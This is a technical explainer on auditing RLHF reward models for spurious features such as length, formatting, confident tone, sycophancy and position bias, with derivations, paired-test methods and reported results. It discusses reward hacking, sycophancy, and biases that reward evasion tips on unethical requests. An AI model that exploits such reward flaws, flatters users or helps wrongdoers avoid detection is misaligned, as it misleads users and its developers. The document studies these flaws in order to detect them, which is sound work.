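# Inspecting Reward Models for Spurious Features Before Policy Optimization

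## How a reward model's spurious features end up in a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models toward goals that are hard to write down as a rule, such as being helpful. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect judgments about which of two responses people prefer and use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Third, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses score higher.

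The reward model is an imperfect substitute for the people who made the judgments. If it scores responses higher merely for being long or agreeing with the user, the policy can become long-winded or agreeable without becoming more useful. It is better to discover this before training the policy, which *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) describes as expensive, sometimes unstable, and something developers must repeat from scratch whenever the reward changes. Scoring a few thousand responses with a finished reward model takes little compute by comparison.

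### Training a reward model

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model. Developers add a small linear layer, the scalar head, which turns the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Generative reward models instead write out a verdict or a critique. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) class the scalar kind as "discriminative" and count among its weaknesses that it gives a single number with no explanation.

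The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The labels come from human annotators, from a prompted language model, or from both, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts the two scores into a probability that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected one $y_r$:

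$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimizes the average of $-\log P$ over the pairs. $P$ depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. $P$ is 50% when the scores are equal, 62% when the preferred response leads by 0.5, and 88% when it leads by 2.

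This loss falls whenever the reward model scores the chosen response further above the rejected one, whatever property of the text causes the difference. Suppose annotators like thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to be long. A reward model can then fit the labels by rewarding thoroughness, length, or a mixture of the two. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same preference data, and that a larger sample does not remove the ambiguity.

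Sometimes the bias comes from the annotators. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how raters' preference for responses that affirm the user's stance passes into the learned reward. In this case the reward model fits its data accurately, but the data differ from what the developers wanted.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested the correlation route by adding a sycophantic phrase to part of an existing preference dataset, so that the phrase became a strong but unreliable sign of the better response. The ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model was vulnerable, and its accuracy on natural examples was generally the lowest of the models compared, particularly when the contamination was heavy.

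A spurious feature is a property of a response that changes its reward without making the response better by the developers' standard. Lamparth and colleagues formally define a feature as spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it when the prompt and the other listed features are held fixed, and they call any other feature structurally relevant. The true reward is the one the developers would use if they could write it down.

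Reward hacking is gaining reward by exploiting flaws in the reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In their account, it occurs when optimization makes outputs with a high learned reward more likely while the true reward falls. This definition concerns a policy under optimization, but a reward model can have a spurious feature that no policy ever exploits.

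### From a reward gap to a change in behavior

The standard training objective balances reward against distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the instruction-following model that training started from:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the reference policy's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of this quantity, so their large $\beta$ is a small one here.)

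*EXACT* (2026) contains a short derivation of the solution. For a fixed prompt, add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to one, and set the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero:

$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

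The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only optimum. It multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. The ratio of any two responses' probabilities is therefore multiplied by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between their rewards. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) states the result in this form.

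The same step works for a feature that a response either has or lacks. Let $p$ be its base rate, the share of the reference policy's responses that have it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over reference responses with the feature, and $m_0$ the average over those without. Summing the optimum over each group gives new odds of

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

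Now suppose the rewards in the two groups have the same distribution, except that the feature adds a constant $D$. Then $m_1 = e^{D/\beta} m_0$, so the odds of the feature are multiplied by $e^{D/\beta}$.

Take a base rate of 2% and a gap of 0.5. The starting odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. With $\beta = 0.25$ the multiplier is $e^2 \approx 7.4$, the new odds are 0.151, and the feature appears in about 13% of responses. With $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier is $e^5 \approx 148$, and the share is about 75%. The base rate matters a good deal too:

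| Base rate | Share at $\beta = 0.25$ | Share at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 13% |
| 2% | 13% | 75% |
| 20% | 65% | 97% |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.5 corresponds to annotators picking the response with the feature about 62% of the time when the two responses are otherwise equal. Even a preference this mild in the labels can lead the policy to produce the feature habitually.

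### The algorithms, and where the calculation fails

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy's weights. Increasing n selects more strongly for high reward, and Shapira and colleagues show that selection amplifies features that are overrepresented among the highest-scoring responses.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses from the current policy and scores them. A second network predicts the reward, and PPO uses that prediction to estimate whether each token did better or worse than expected. It then makes the better tokens more likely and the worse ones less likely, clipping the objective so that moving those probabilities far in a single update brings no further gain.

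Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use PPO's value network. It samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the rewards of the others in its group. It keeps PPO's clipping, but usually adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term instead of subtracting it from the reward.

PPO and GRPO only approximate the optimum above. Hamidieh and colleagues note that limited model capacity and imperfect optimization can leave a trained policy short of it. The shortfall can be enormous at the settings people use. Lamparth and colleagues ran GRPO with $\beta = 0.02$ for 600 steps. At the optimum for that $\beta$, a reward gap of 0.5 would multiply a feature's odds by about 72 billion, which is not a reasonable forecast for 600 steps. Lambert reports that many implementations of reinforcement learning for reasoning switch the KL penalty off altogether.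 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as $\beta$ goes to zero, the ideal policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference policy can produce at all. How close a real run gets to that policy then depends on when training stops.

Doubling every reward at a fixed $\beta$ has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$, so a reward gap of 0.5 can't be interpreted without knowing $\beta$. Two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies. Some training recipes also rescale rewards. Hamidieh and colleagues say that the GRPO recipe used for one of their sets of policies discards the reward's scale, in which case the raw gap can't be used directly in the formula.

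The training schedule also matters. Some runs periodically reset the reference policy to the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, k rounds of this are equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by k. In its experiments, the equivalence held for the learned reward, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a lower $\beta$. Two runs with the same theoretical optimum can therefore differ in true reward, which is what an auditor cares about.

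The constant gap is the other idealization, and probably the more misleading one for somebody reading an audit. Suppose the gap is 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, which still averages 0.5, and the base rate is 2% everywhere. At $\beta = 0.25$ the feature's overall share rises to about 27%, twice what the average gap suggests. At $\beta = 0.1$ it reaches only 51%, against 75% for the constant gap, because the share stays at 2% on the prompts where the gap is 0. Gaps also vary among responses to a single prompt. Shapira and colleagues prove that under weak optimization the direction of change follows the difference in mean reward, but that under stronger optimization a few rare responses with extreme rewards can reverse it. The mean gap is a good first measurement, but it can miss these responses.

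Wrongly accepting bad responses and wrongly rejecting good ones also have different effects. Agrawal and colleagues study reward models that score individual reasoning steps. They prove that, in best-of-n with a yes-or-no reward, wrongly rejecting good responses only slows the approach to perfect selection as n grows, while wrongly accepting bad ones limits how accurate selection can become. For example, if half the samples are good and the reward model accepts all of those plus 30% of the bad ones, the share of good selections never exceeds 77%. This is a reason to look hardest for features the reward model overrates.

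### The usual suspects

Length is the best-known spurious feature. Suppose a user asks for 17 times 6. One response gives 102 with a line of working. Another restates the question, explains what multiplication is, and checks the result twice. A length-biased reward model scores the second response higher, although the user learns nothing more from it.

Formatting includes bold type, lists and headings. Adding a bold heading and "Sure!" before "Go to bed at the same time every night" doesn't change the advice. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures possible spurious features of this kind by counting bold markers, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks.

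Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied belief even when it conflicts with the facts. For example, if a user asks why so-called experts lie about climate change, a sycophantic response speculates about the experts' motives instead of correcting the premise. Sycophancy can't be detected with a simple count, because whether a response is sycophantic depends on what the user said.

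A confident tone is easier to isolate. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compares the same answer with two openings, "The answer is" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". If the confident version scores higher even when the answer is wrong, the reward model favors confidence for its own sake.

Wang and colleagues argue that policies drift toward such features because producing them is easier than reasoning better. Their argument does not limit the list to these four, and nobody writing such a list in advance would have thought to include the mentions of goblins that spread through OpenAI models' answers.

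### Stating the standard first

None of these properties is a fault in itself. Somebody who asks for a packing list wants a list, and a warning about a drug interaction may need three paragraphs. *UNMASK* (2026) shows how much the meaning of a feature varies with the prompt, using an automated search for features that separate preferred from rejected responses in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models with six subsets. On the safety prompts, apologetic refusals marked the preferred response without exception, with an odds ratio of 161. In the Focus subset, length and formatting marked the rejected response. These results describe the benchmark's labels rather than any reward model's behavior, but they bear on what an auditor should want from a reward model. It should favor an apologetic refusal when a user asks for help poisoning someone, but the same preference is spurious when the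 question is about bread.

Auditors have to define correct reward model behavior before they measure anything. For length, Fein and colleagues require that it make no difference to the reward when the correctness of the answer is held fixed, rather than requiring "global length neutrality". Their standard also catches a reward model that punishes long answers, which a search for verbosity alone would miss. For expressions of doubt, they set out a full ranking for reward models that are competent at the task. A plain correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, which should score at least as high as a hedged wrong one, with the plain wrong answer last. This ranking is specific enough to dispute, since a hedged correct answer is arguably better than a plain one when the evidence is thin.

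Some features are hard to classify as spurious or not. Lamparth and colleagues observe that length is partly informative about quality, so it may count as structurally relevant under their definition even where quality doesn't justify all of its effect on the reward. Separating the justified part of the effect from the rest takes stronger evidence than preference data provide, such as controlled edits or trusted labels of quality. Their definition is also relative to a particular distribution of prompts and responses, so a classification made on exam questions may not hold for requests for advice.

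Once a standard is set, it makes sense to begin with the checks that take the least effort, which compare pairs of responses that differ in one suspected feature. Automated search can then look for features that nobody listed, and tools that examine the reward model's internal activations can help show what its scores depend on. Pilot runs, in which a small policy or a best-of-n sampler optimizes against the reward model, come next because optimization reaches responses that a fixed test set does not contain. The last steps are repair and another round of the same tests and pilots. The retest has to cover more than the repaired feature, since Lamparth and colleagues find that suppressing one bias can push the policy toward another.

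## Testing for known biases with paired responses

An auditor can test whether a reward model favors bold text by making a second version of a response that differs only in its bolding, then comparing the two rewards. The two versions form a counterfactual pair because each shows how the other would have scored with the feature switched. The test needs only the reward model's scores, so it works even when the auditor can't access the weights.

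### The procedure

A test of one feature goes like this:

1. Choose prompts, preferably from the pool the policy will train on.
2. Take a response to each prompt, preferably one the reference policy wrote, and add or remove the feature to make the second version. A script can strip out bold markers. Changing the tone takes a person or a language model.
3. Check that both versions are equally correct. For a math problem this means comparing the final answers, but for open-ended advice somebody has to read both.
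4. Score both versions under the same prompt.
5. Subtract the scores, average the differences over the prompts, and report the average with a confidence interval.

That average is the bias strength. If $y_i^1$ is the version with the feature and $y_i^0$ the version without it, then

$$\hat{B} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i, \qquad d_i = r(x_i, y_i^1) - r(x_i, y_i^0)$$

A 95% interval is $\hat{B} \pm t\,s/\sqrt{N}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $t$ is about 2 for large samples. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses causal inference terms to define the quantity that $\hat{B}$ estimates as an average treatment effect, which is the expected change in reward from switching the feature while everything else about the response stays fixed.

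Here is an invented example with eight prompts:

| Prompt | Plain | Bold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I remove a coffee stain? | 3.1 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| When did the Berlin Wall fall? | 5.2 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Write a condolence note. | 1.8 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Why is the sky blue? | 4.4 | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| Explain compound interest. | 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Suggest a name for my cat. | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
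| How do vaccines work? | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| What is a comma splice? | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

The bias strength is 0.40, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.69 (the critical value of $t$ for eight pairs is 2.36). If the auditor had treated the sixteen scores as two unrelated groups, the interval would have run from about −1.6 to 2.4, because the scores vary much more from prompt to prompt than between the two versions. When several pairs share a prompt, the auditor should average them before computing the interval, because counting them as independent makes it too narrow.

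Bias strength is measured in the reward model's own units, whose scale varies a lot between models. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues measured an average gap between chosen and rejected responses of 10.7 for one reward model and 2.8 for another. A bias strength of 0.5 is about 5% of the first gap and 18% of the second. Comparisons of reward models should report a ratio like this, but forecasting the policy's behavior still requires the raw gap.

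Many studies report only a win rate, the share of pairs in which the version with the feature scores higher. In the example it is seven out of eight, and it would be the same if every winning margin were 0.01. *DynaCF* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce reward models' reliance on such shortcuts, uses two other measures. It starts from a chosen and a rejected response and rewrites the chosen one to neutralize its formatting, length or tone. The first measure is the absolute change in the margin between chosen and rejected. The rejected response's score cancels out, which leaves $|d_i|$, so this measure can't distinguish a reward for the feature from a penalty. The second is whether the rewritten response now scores below the rejected one, which shows whether the bias is large enough to change a decision.

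### Why the comparison has to stay within a prompt

Correlating reward with length across a few thousand existing responses, without editing any of them, can misrepresent how length affects reward because the responses answer different questions. Suppose two answers to a coding question have 300 and 400 words and score 6.0 and 5.5, while two answers to a trivia question have 20 and 60 words and score 1.0 and 0.5. The correlation between length and reward over all four answers is 0.94, yet the longer answer to each question scores half a point lower. A policy can't change the question it is given, so it would get a higher reward on the trivia question by giving the shorter answer.

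The covariance of reward $r$ and length $L$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r, L) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r, L \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[L \mid x]\big)$$

The first term on the right side is the average covariance within prompts, and the second is the covariance between the prompts' averages. Adding a constant $c(x)$ to all the rewards for a prompt changes only the second term. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note in *Poolwise* (2026) that such a constant doesn't change any comparison within a prompt or any best-of-n choice. Lamparth and colleagues point out that it also doesn't change the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, because it multiplies every response's weight by the same factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine $c(x)$, so a pooled correlation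 partly reflects an arbitrary constant that doesn't affect the policy.

The difference is large in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models to score responses from HelpSteer2, a human-rated dataset. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in reward, but roughly none of the variance in the human ratings. Fein and colleagues scored 64 responses to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Across five reward models, the average size of the correlation between reward and length was 0.32 when they pooled the responses and 0.10 within prompts. The pooled figure matters when someone uses a reward model to filter a dataset, because responses to different prompts then compete for inclusion.

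A correlation within prompts still doesn't isolate the feature, because longer answers to the same question may also be better. Comparing the chosen and rejected responses in a benchmark has the same problem. *UNMASK* identifies a didactic opening as a mark of the preferred response in RewardBench 2's math subset, and markdown headers in its factuality subset. A reward model could score well on either subset by favoring the style. Edited pairs are meant to avoid this problem by changing only the feature being tested.

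### Length and formatting

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: three from the Skywork V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one from OpenAssistant that uses the language model DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, 100 times, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution into a much wordier version, averaging 477 words. The researchers counted how often each reward model scored the concise and verbose versions of the correct solution above the incorrect one.

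| Reward model | Concise correct wins | Verbose correct wins | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa doesn't reliably score correct solutions above wrong ones when their lengths are similar, yet it would look like the best of the five models in a test that used only the verbose versions. The four newer models have the opposite problem. Their developers curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and the researchers conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. Padding is a fair reason to score a verbose solution below a concise one, but it doesn't justify scoring a correct solution below a wrong one.

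The direction of a length bias also depends on what makes a response long. Within AlpacaEval prompts, Skywork-Llama-8B's reward correlated with length at +0.13, although the same model penalized the verbose math solutions. Longer answers to open-ended requests often contain more content, whereas a rewriter that has to double the length of a finished solution mostly adds padding. A finding of bias against length is therefore incomplete unless the auditor describes how the responses were lengthened.

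*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains correct and incorrect responses to each prompt in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed markdown. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The reward model with the best average at the time chose correctly 89.0% of the time when the correct response was more elaborate, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% (28.4% on math) when the incorrect response was more elaborate. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct showed the reverse pattern, with 57.5% when style favored the correct response and 69.4% when it favored the incorrect one. Somebody choosing a model by the hardest comparisons alone would pick SOLAR, even though its judgments also depend on style, so the difference between the two figures is a better guide to style bias.

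*RM-Bench* changes several length and markdown features at once. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested formatting features one at a time. They took responses from seven language models that contained a given feature and removed that feature, which gave 200 pairs per feature. The table shows how often the version with the feature won, counting ties as half a win. The first two rows are a prompted language model and a generative critic, and the other three are reward models.

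| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% | 88.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 77.75% | 75% | 85% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |

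With 200 pairs, a model that has no preference will usually score the formatted version higher in 43% to 57% of them. By that measure, ArmoRM has no preference about lists or emojis, but it scored the bold version higher in almost every pair. Testing one kind of formatting is evidently not enough to rule out a bias on another. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to remove several biases, none of them about format. It has a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists.

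### Hedging, answer order and the user's opinion

To test the effect of expressing doubt, Fein and colleagues put their hedged opening in front of answers from four question sets (MMLU, PlausibleQA, BigBench and a multiple-choice version of GSM8K) and checked whether a hedged correct answer still outscored a plain wrong one. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. (The main text writes "22.6%", but the breakdown by model is in points.) The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. On the GSM8K math questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

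On the math questions, all four newer models scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version more than 99% of the time, whether or not they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly. A penalty for hedging would be easier to defend if it shrank on questions where the reward model was wrong. The AllenAI model came closer to this on PlausibleQA, where it favored the plain version 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 23.5% when it had not.

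To test for position bias, the researchers moved the correct option through positions A to D of a multiple-choice prompt and recorded the accuracy at each position. The paper summarizes the standard deviations of accuracy across the four positions as 2 to 28%. The detailed results range from 0.8 points for Skywork-Llama-8B on MMLU to 27.7 for DeBERTa on math. The gap between a model's best and worst positions is larger than its standard deviation. In a second version, the prompt listed the options in an ordinary sentence. DeBERTa did better when the correct option came last, and the other models generally did better when it came first. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap between first and last was 24.3 points on math and zero on BigBench.

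This test changes the prompt but keeps the responses the same, so a difference in raw rewards would include the arbitrary constant that the reward model adds for each prompt. Comparing how the model ranks the responses under each version of the prompt avoids this problem.

The sycophancy test also edits the prompt, by adding "I think the answer is" and a suggestion to the user's message. Fein and colleagues restricted it to questions on which the reward model gave the correct answer the highest score when the user made no suggestion. Agreeing with a wrong user then can't pass for reasonable deference on a question the model found hard. They measured agreement with wrong and right users separately:

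| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The ideal is 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. DeBERTa and the AllenAI model look about equally bad when the user is wrong. However, DeBERTa's results hardly depend on whether the user is right, while the AllenAI model almost always prefers a correct answer that the user supports.

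The researchers also looked at questions that a reward model had originally got wrong, where following a correct suggestion is useful. On math, the AllenAI model followed a correct suggestion 96% of the time on such questions, and followed a wrong one 76% of the time on questions it had got right. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the figures were 35% and 25%. An auditor who measured only how often models follow wrong suggestions might choose a reward model that responds little to users' suggestions, even correct ones. The test covers short factual answers, so it leaves out flattery and agreement on matters of opinion.

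Reward models may also favor the writing style of a particular language model. To measure this, Fein and colleagues computed each response's per-byte probability under one language model, compared with the median of nine others, and correlated the result with the reward. The correlations averaged only 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This evidence is weaker than that from the paired tests because the correlations pool 4,800 responses to 2,400 prompts, and the responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may be better answers. A paired follow-up would have one language model rephrase another's answers without changing their claims.

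### Edits that change several things at once

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to write paired responses for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. In their example of a length edit, the original sentence is that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also mentions jogging, a figure of 30 minutes a day, and cortisol. A reward model that prefers the longer version may be responding to its length, its extra information or its technical vocabulary.

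Reber and colleagues built a test case in which they knew that an opening vowel had no effect on a review's score. They took film reviews that began with a vowel, put typos in 30% of the words, and had GPT-4o rewrite each review to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked. One review scored −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it, as if an opening vowel lowered the score by two points. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6. Both rewrites were free of typos, so comparing them gave the correct effect of zero.

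Their method applies this double rewrite throughout. Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ for a rewrite that adds the feature and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ for one that removes it. For a response that starts with the feature, the difference becomes

$$d_i = r\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big) - r\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(y_i,0)\big)$$

The correction assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unintended change in both directions, and that those changes affect the reward independently of the feature. The first assumption holds well for typo fixes but poorly when the feature is length, since a rewriter tends to add facts when it lengthens a response and drop them when it shortens one. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double rewrite for their pairs, which wouldn't remove this problem.

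The correction can still change a conclusion. When Reber and colleagues applied it to several leading reward models of the time, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than the difference in average reward between long and short responses. They propose that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of comparing those averages.

They also warn that adding a feature to responses that lack it can have a different average effect from removing it from responses that have it. Zhang and colleagues removed formatting, while Fein and colleagues added hedges. If few of the reference policy's responses have the feature, training will mostly act on responses that lack it, so the effect of adding it is more relevant.

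The auditor can catch some of these problems by counting words, formatting marks and factual claims in both versions and discarding pairs that differ in unintended ways. A control edit, such as a paraphrase that leaves the feature unchanged, also helps measure how much rewriting alone changes the reward.

### Prompts that don't represent the training run

Bias measurements vary widely with the prompts. In Fein and colleagues' tests, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the answer that agreed with a mistaken user on 51% of the math questions and 12% of the PlausibleQA questions. When both answers were wrong, the AllenAI model preferred the hedged one 6% of the time on math and 63% of the time on PlausibleQA. An average over the question sets therefore depends on how many questions each set contains, and even a narrow confidence interval only describes uncertainty about prompts like those in the sample.

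Auditors should report bias strength separately for each kind of prompt and weight any average by the mix of prompts in the planned training run. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests use questions with checkable answers. Such questions make it easy to hold correctness fixed, but developers need reward models most for requests without checkable answers.

### When neutrality is the wrong target

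Zhang and colleagues consider a reward model unbiased if the win rate is near 50%. This makes sense if the feature has no value to the reader, which isn't obviously true of lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead had three people judge each of 100 pairs for each of their five features, and compared the majority's choice with the model's. They report the skew, which is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature, and the miscalibration rate, which is the share in which the model disagrees with the human majority.

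The tested preference models chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs, which would be a severe bias if 50% were the target. But the reward models among them disagreed with the human majority on lists only about 15% of the time, less than for any other feature. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. The skew can also look harmless when the individual judgments are poor. Suppose people prefer the flattering response in the first 50 of 100 pairs and a reward model prefers it in the last 50. Both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on every pair. The results for sycophancy were a milder case of this, with the reward models' skew close to that of the annotators but their miscalibration still substantial.

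Human preference is a poor standard for judging sycophancy because raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them. It is more useful for formatting, where much of the goal is convenience for readers. Even then, a reward gap isn't safe to optimize just because it matches readers' preferences. If readers mildly prefer bold text, training can make the policy use it habitually.

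## Searching for biases nobody has listed

A paired test can only measure a feature that somebody has already thought of. To find others, an auditor can collect many responses to the same prompt and look for what the highest-scoring ones have in common. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy automated this in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) by having language models suggest and test features. Like a paired test, the search needs only the reward model's scores.

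### From suggestions to tested candidates

The researchers wrote 20 prompt topics, such as how-to guides and opinions on political figures, and searched each one separately. For a given topic, the search goes like this:

1. A language model writes prompts on the topic. Six open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer them, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads several answers to one prompt, sorted by score, and suggests features that might explain the order. Clustering then reduces roughly 250 suggestions to 64.
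3. GPT-5 mini edits responses to add each feature while changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores both versions, which gives the bias strength. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better version of each pair.
4. The program drops candidates with a low bias strength, then candidates the judge favors. It keeps the 16 that come closest to combining the highest bias strength with the lowest judge win rate.
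5. A language model writes four variations on each survivor. The survivors and their variations go back to step 3 with new prompts, for five rounds of testing in all.

In step 2, the researchers reverse the scores, so that the best-rewarded answers appear to be the worst, and ask a language model what the low-scoring answers have in common. This steers the language model toward features that readers might dislike. The instructions don't mention that the scores come from a reward model, because that might prompt the language model to list biases described in its training data.

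A feature counts as a bias if its bias strength is above zero and its win rate with the judge is below 0.5.

Each topic ended with about ten candidates. The researchers tested these on new prompts, with edits by three models from different companies (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast). When an auditor tests many candidates, some will pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction compensates by multiplying each p-value by the number of candidates, so with ten candidates a result needs an uncorrected p-value below 0.005 to count as significant at 0.05. The researchers applied it to the tests of both the reward model's preference and the judge's. They then read the remaining candidates and removed duplicates and features that people wouldn't mind.

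### Ten confirmed biases in one reward model

Wang and colleagues ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B (called Skywork-Llama-8B in the previous section), which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The search produced 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics. For the final test on unseen prompts, they calculated a p-value for each of the three rewriters, doubled the median, and multiplied the result by 17. A candidate therefore needed support from at least two rewriters to fall below the 0.01 threshold. Ten candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge. The reward gaps and win rates below are averages over the three rewriters, and the last column gives the share of the original responses that already had the feature.

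| Topic | Feature | Reward gap | Judge win rate | Already present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | 1.21 | 0.13 | 1.6% |
| AI consciousness | Explanations of technical terms in parentheses | 1.72 | 0.34 | 5.5% |
| AI consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | 0.79 | 0.12 | 10.2% |
| Political opinions | Opening claim to be objective and unbiased | 1.27 | 0.39 | 0.4% |
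| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 1.16 | 0.02 | 0.0% |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for the user's vigilance | 0.56 | 0.22 | 33.1% |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.82 | 0.21 | 6.0% |
| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | 1.21 | 0.33 | 16.5% |
| Unethical requests | Checklist for reporting the behavior | 1.47 | 0.20 | 0.0% |
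| Unethical requests | Common mistakes that get people caught | 1.19 | 0.34 | 5.5% |

The last column gives a rough base rate for each feature. A third of the responses about conspiracy theories already praised the user's vigilance, so that bias may be more urgent to fix even though its reward gap is the smallest in the table. None of the sampled responses used triple spacing, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found.

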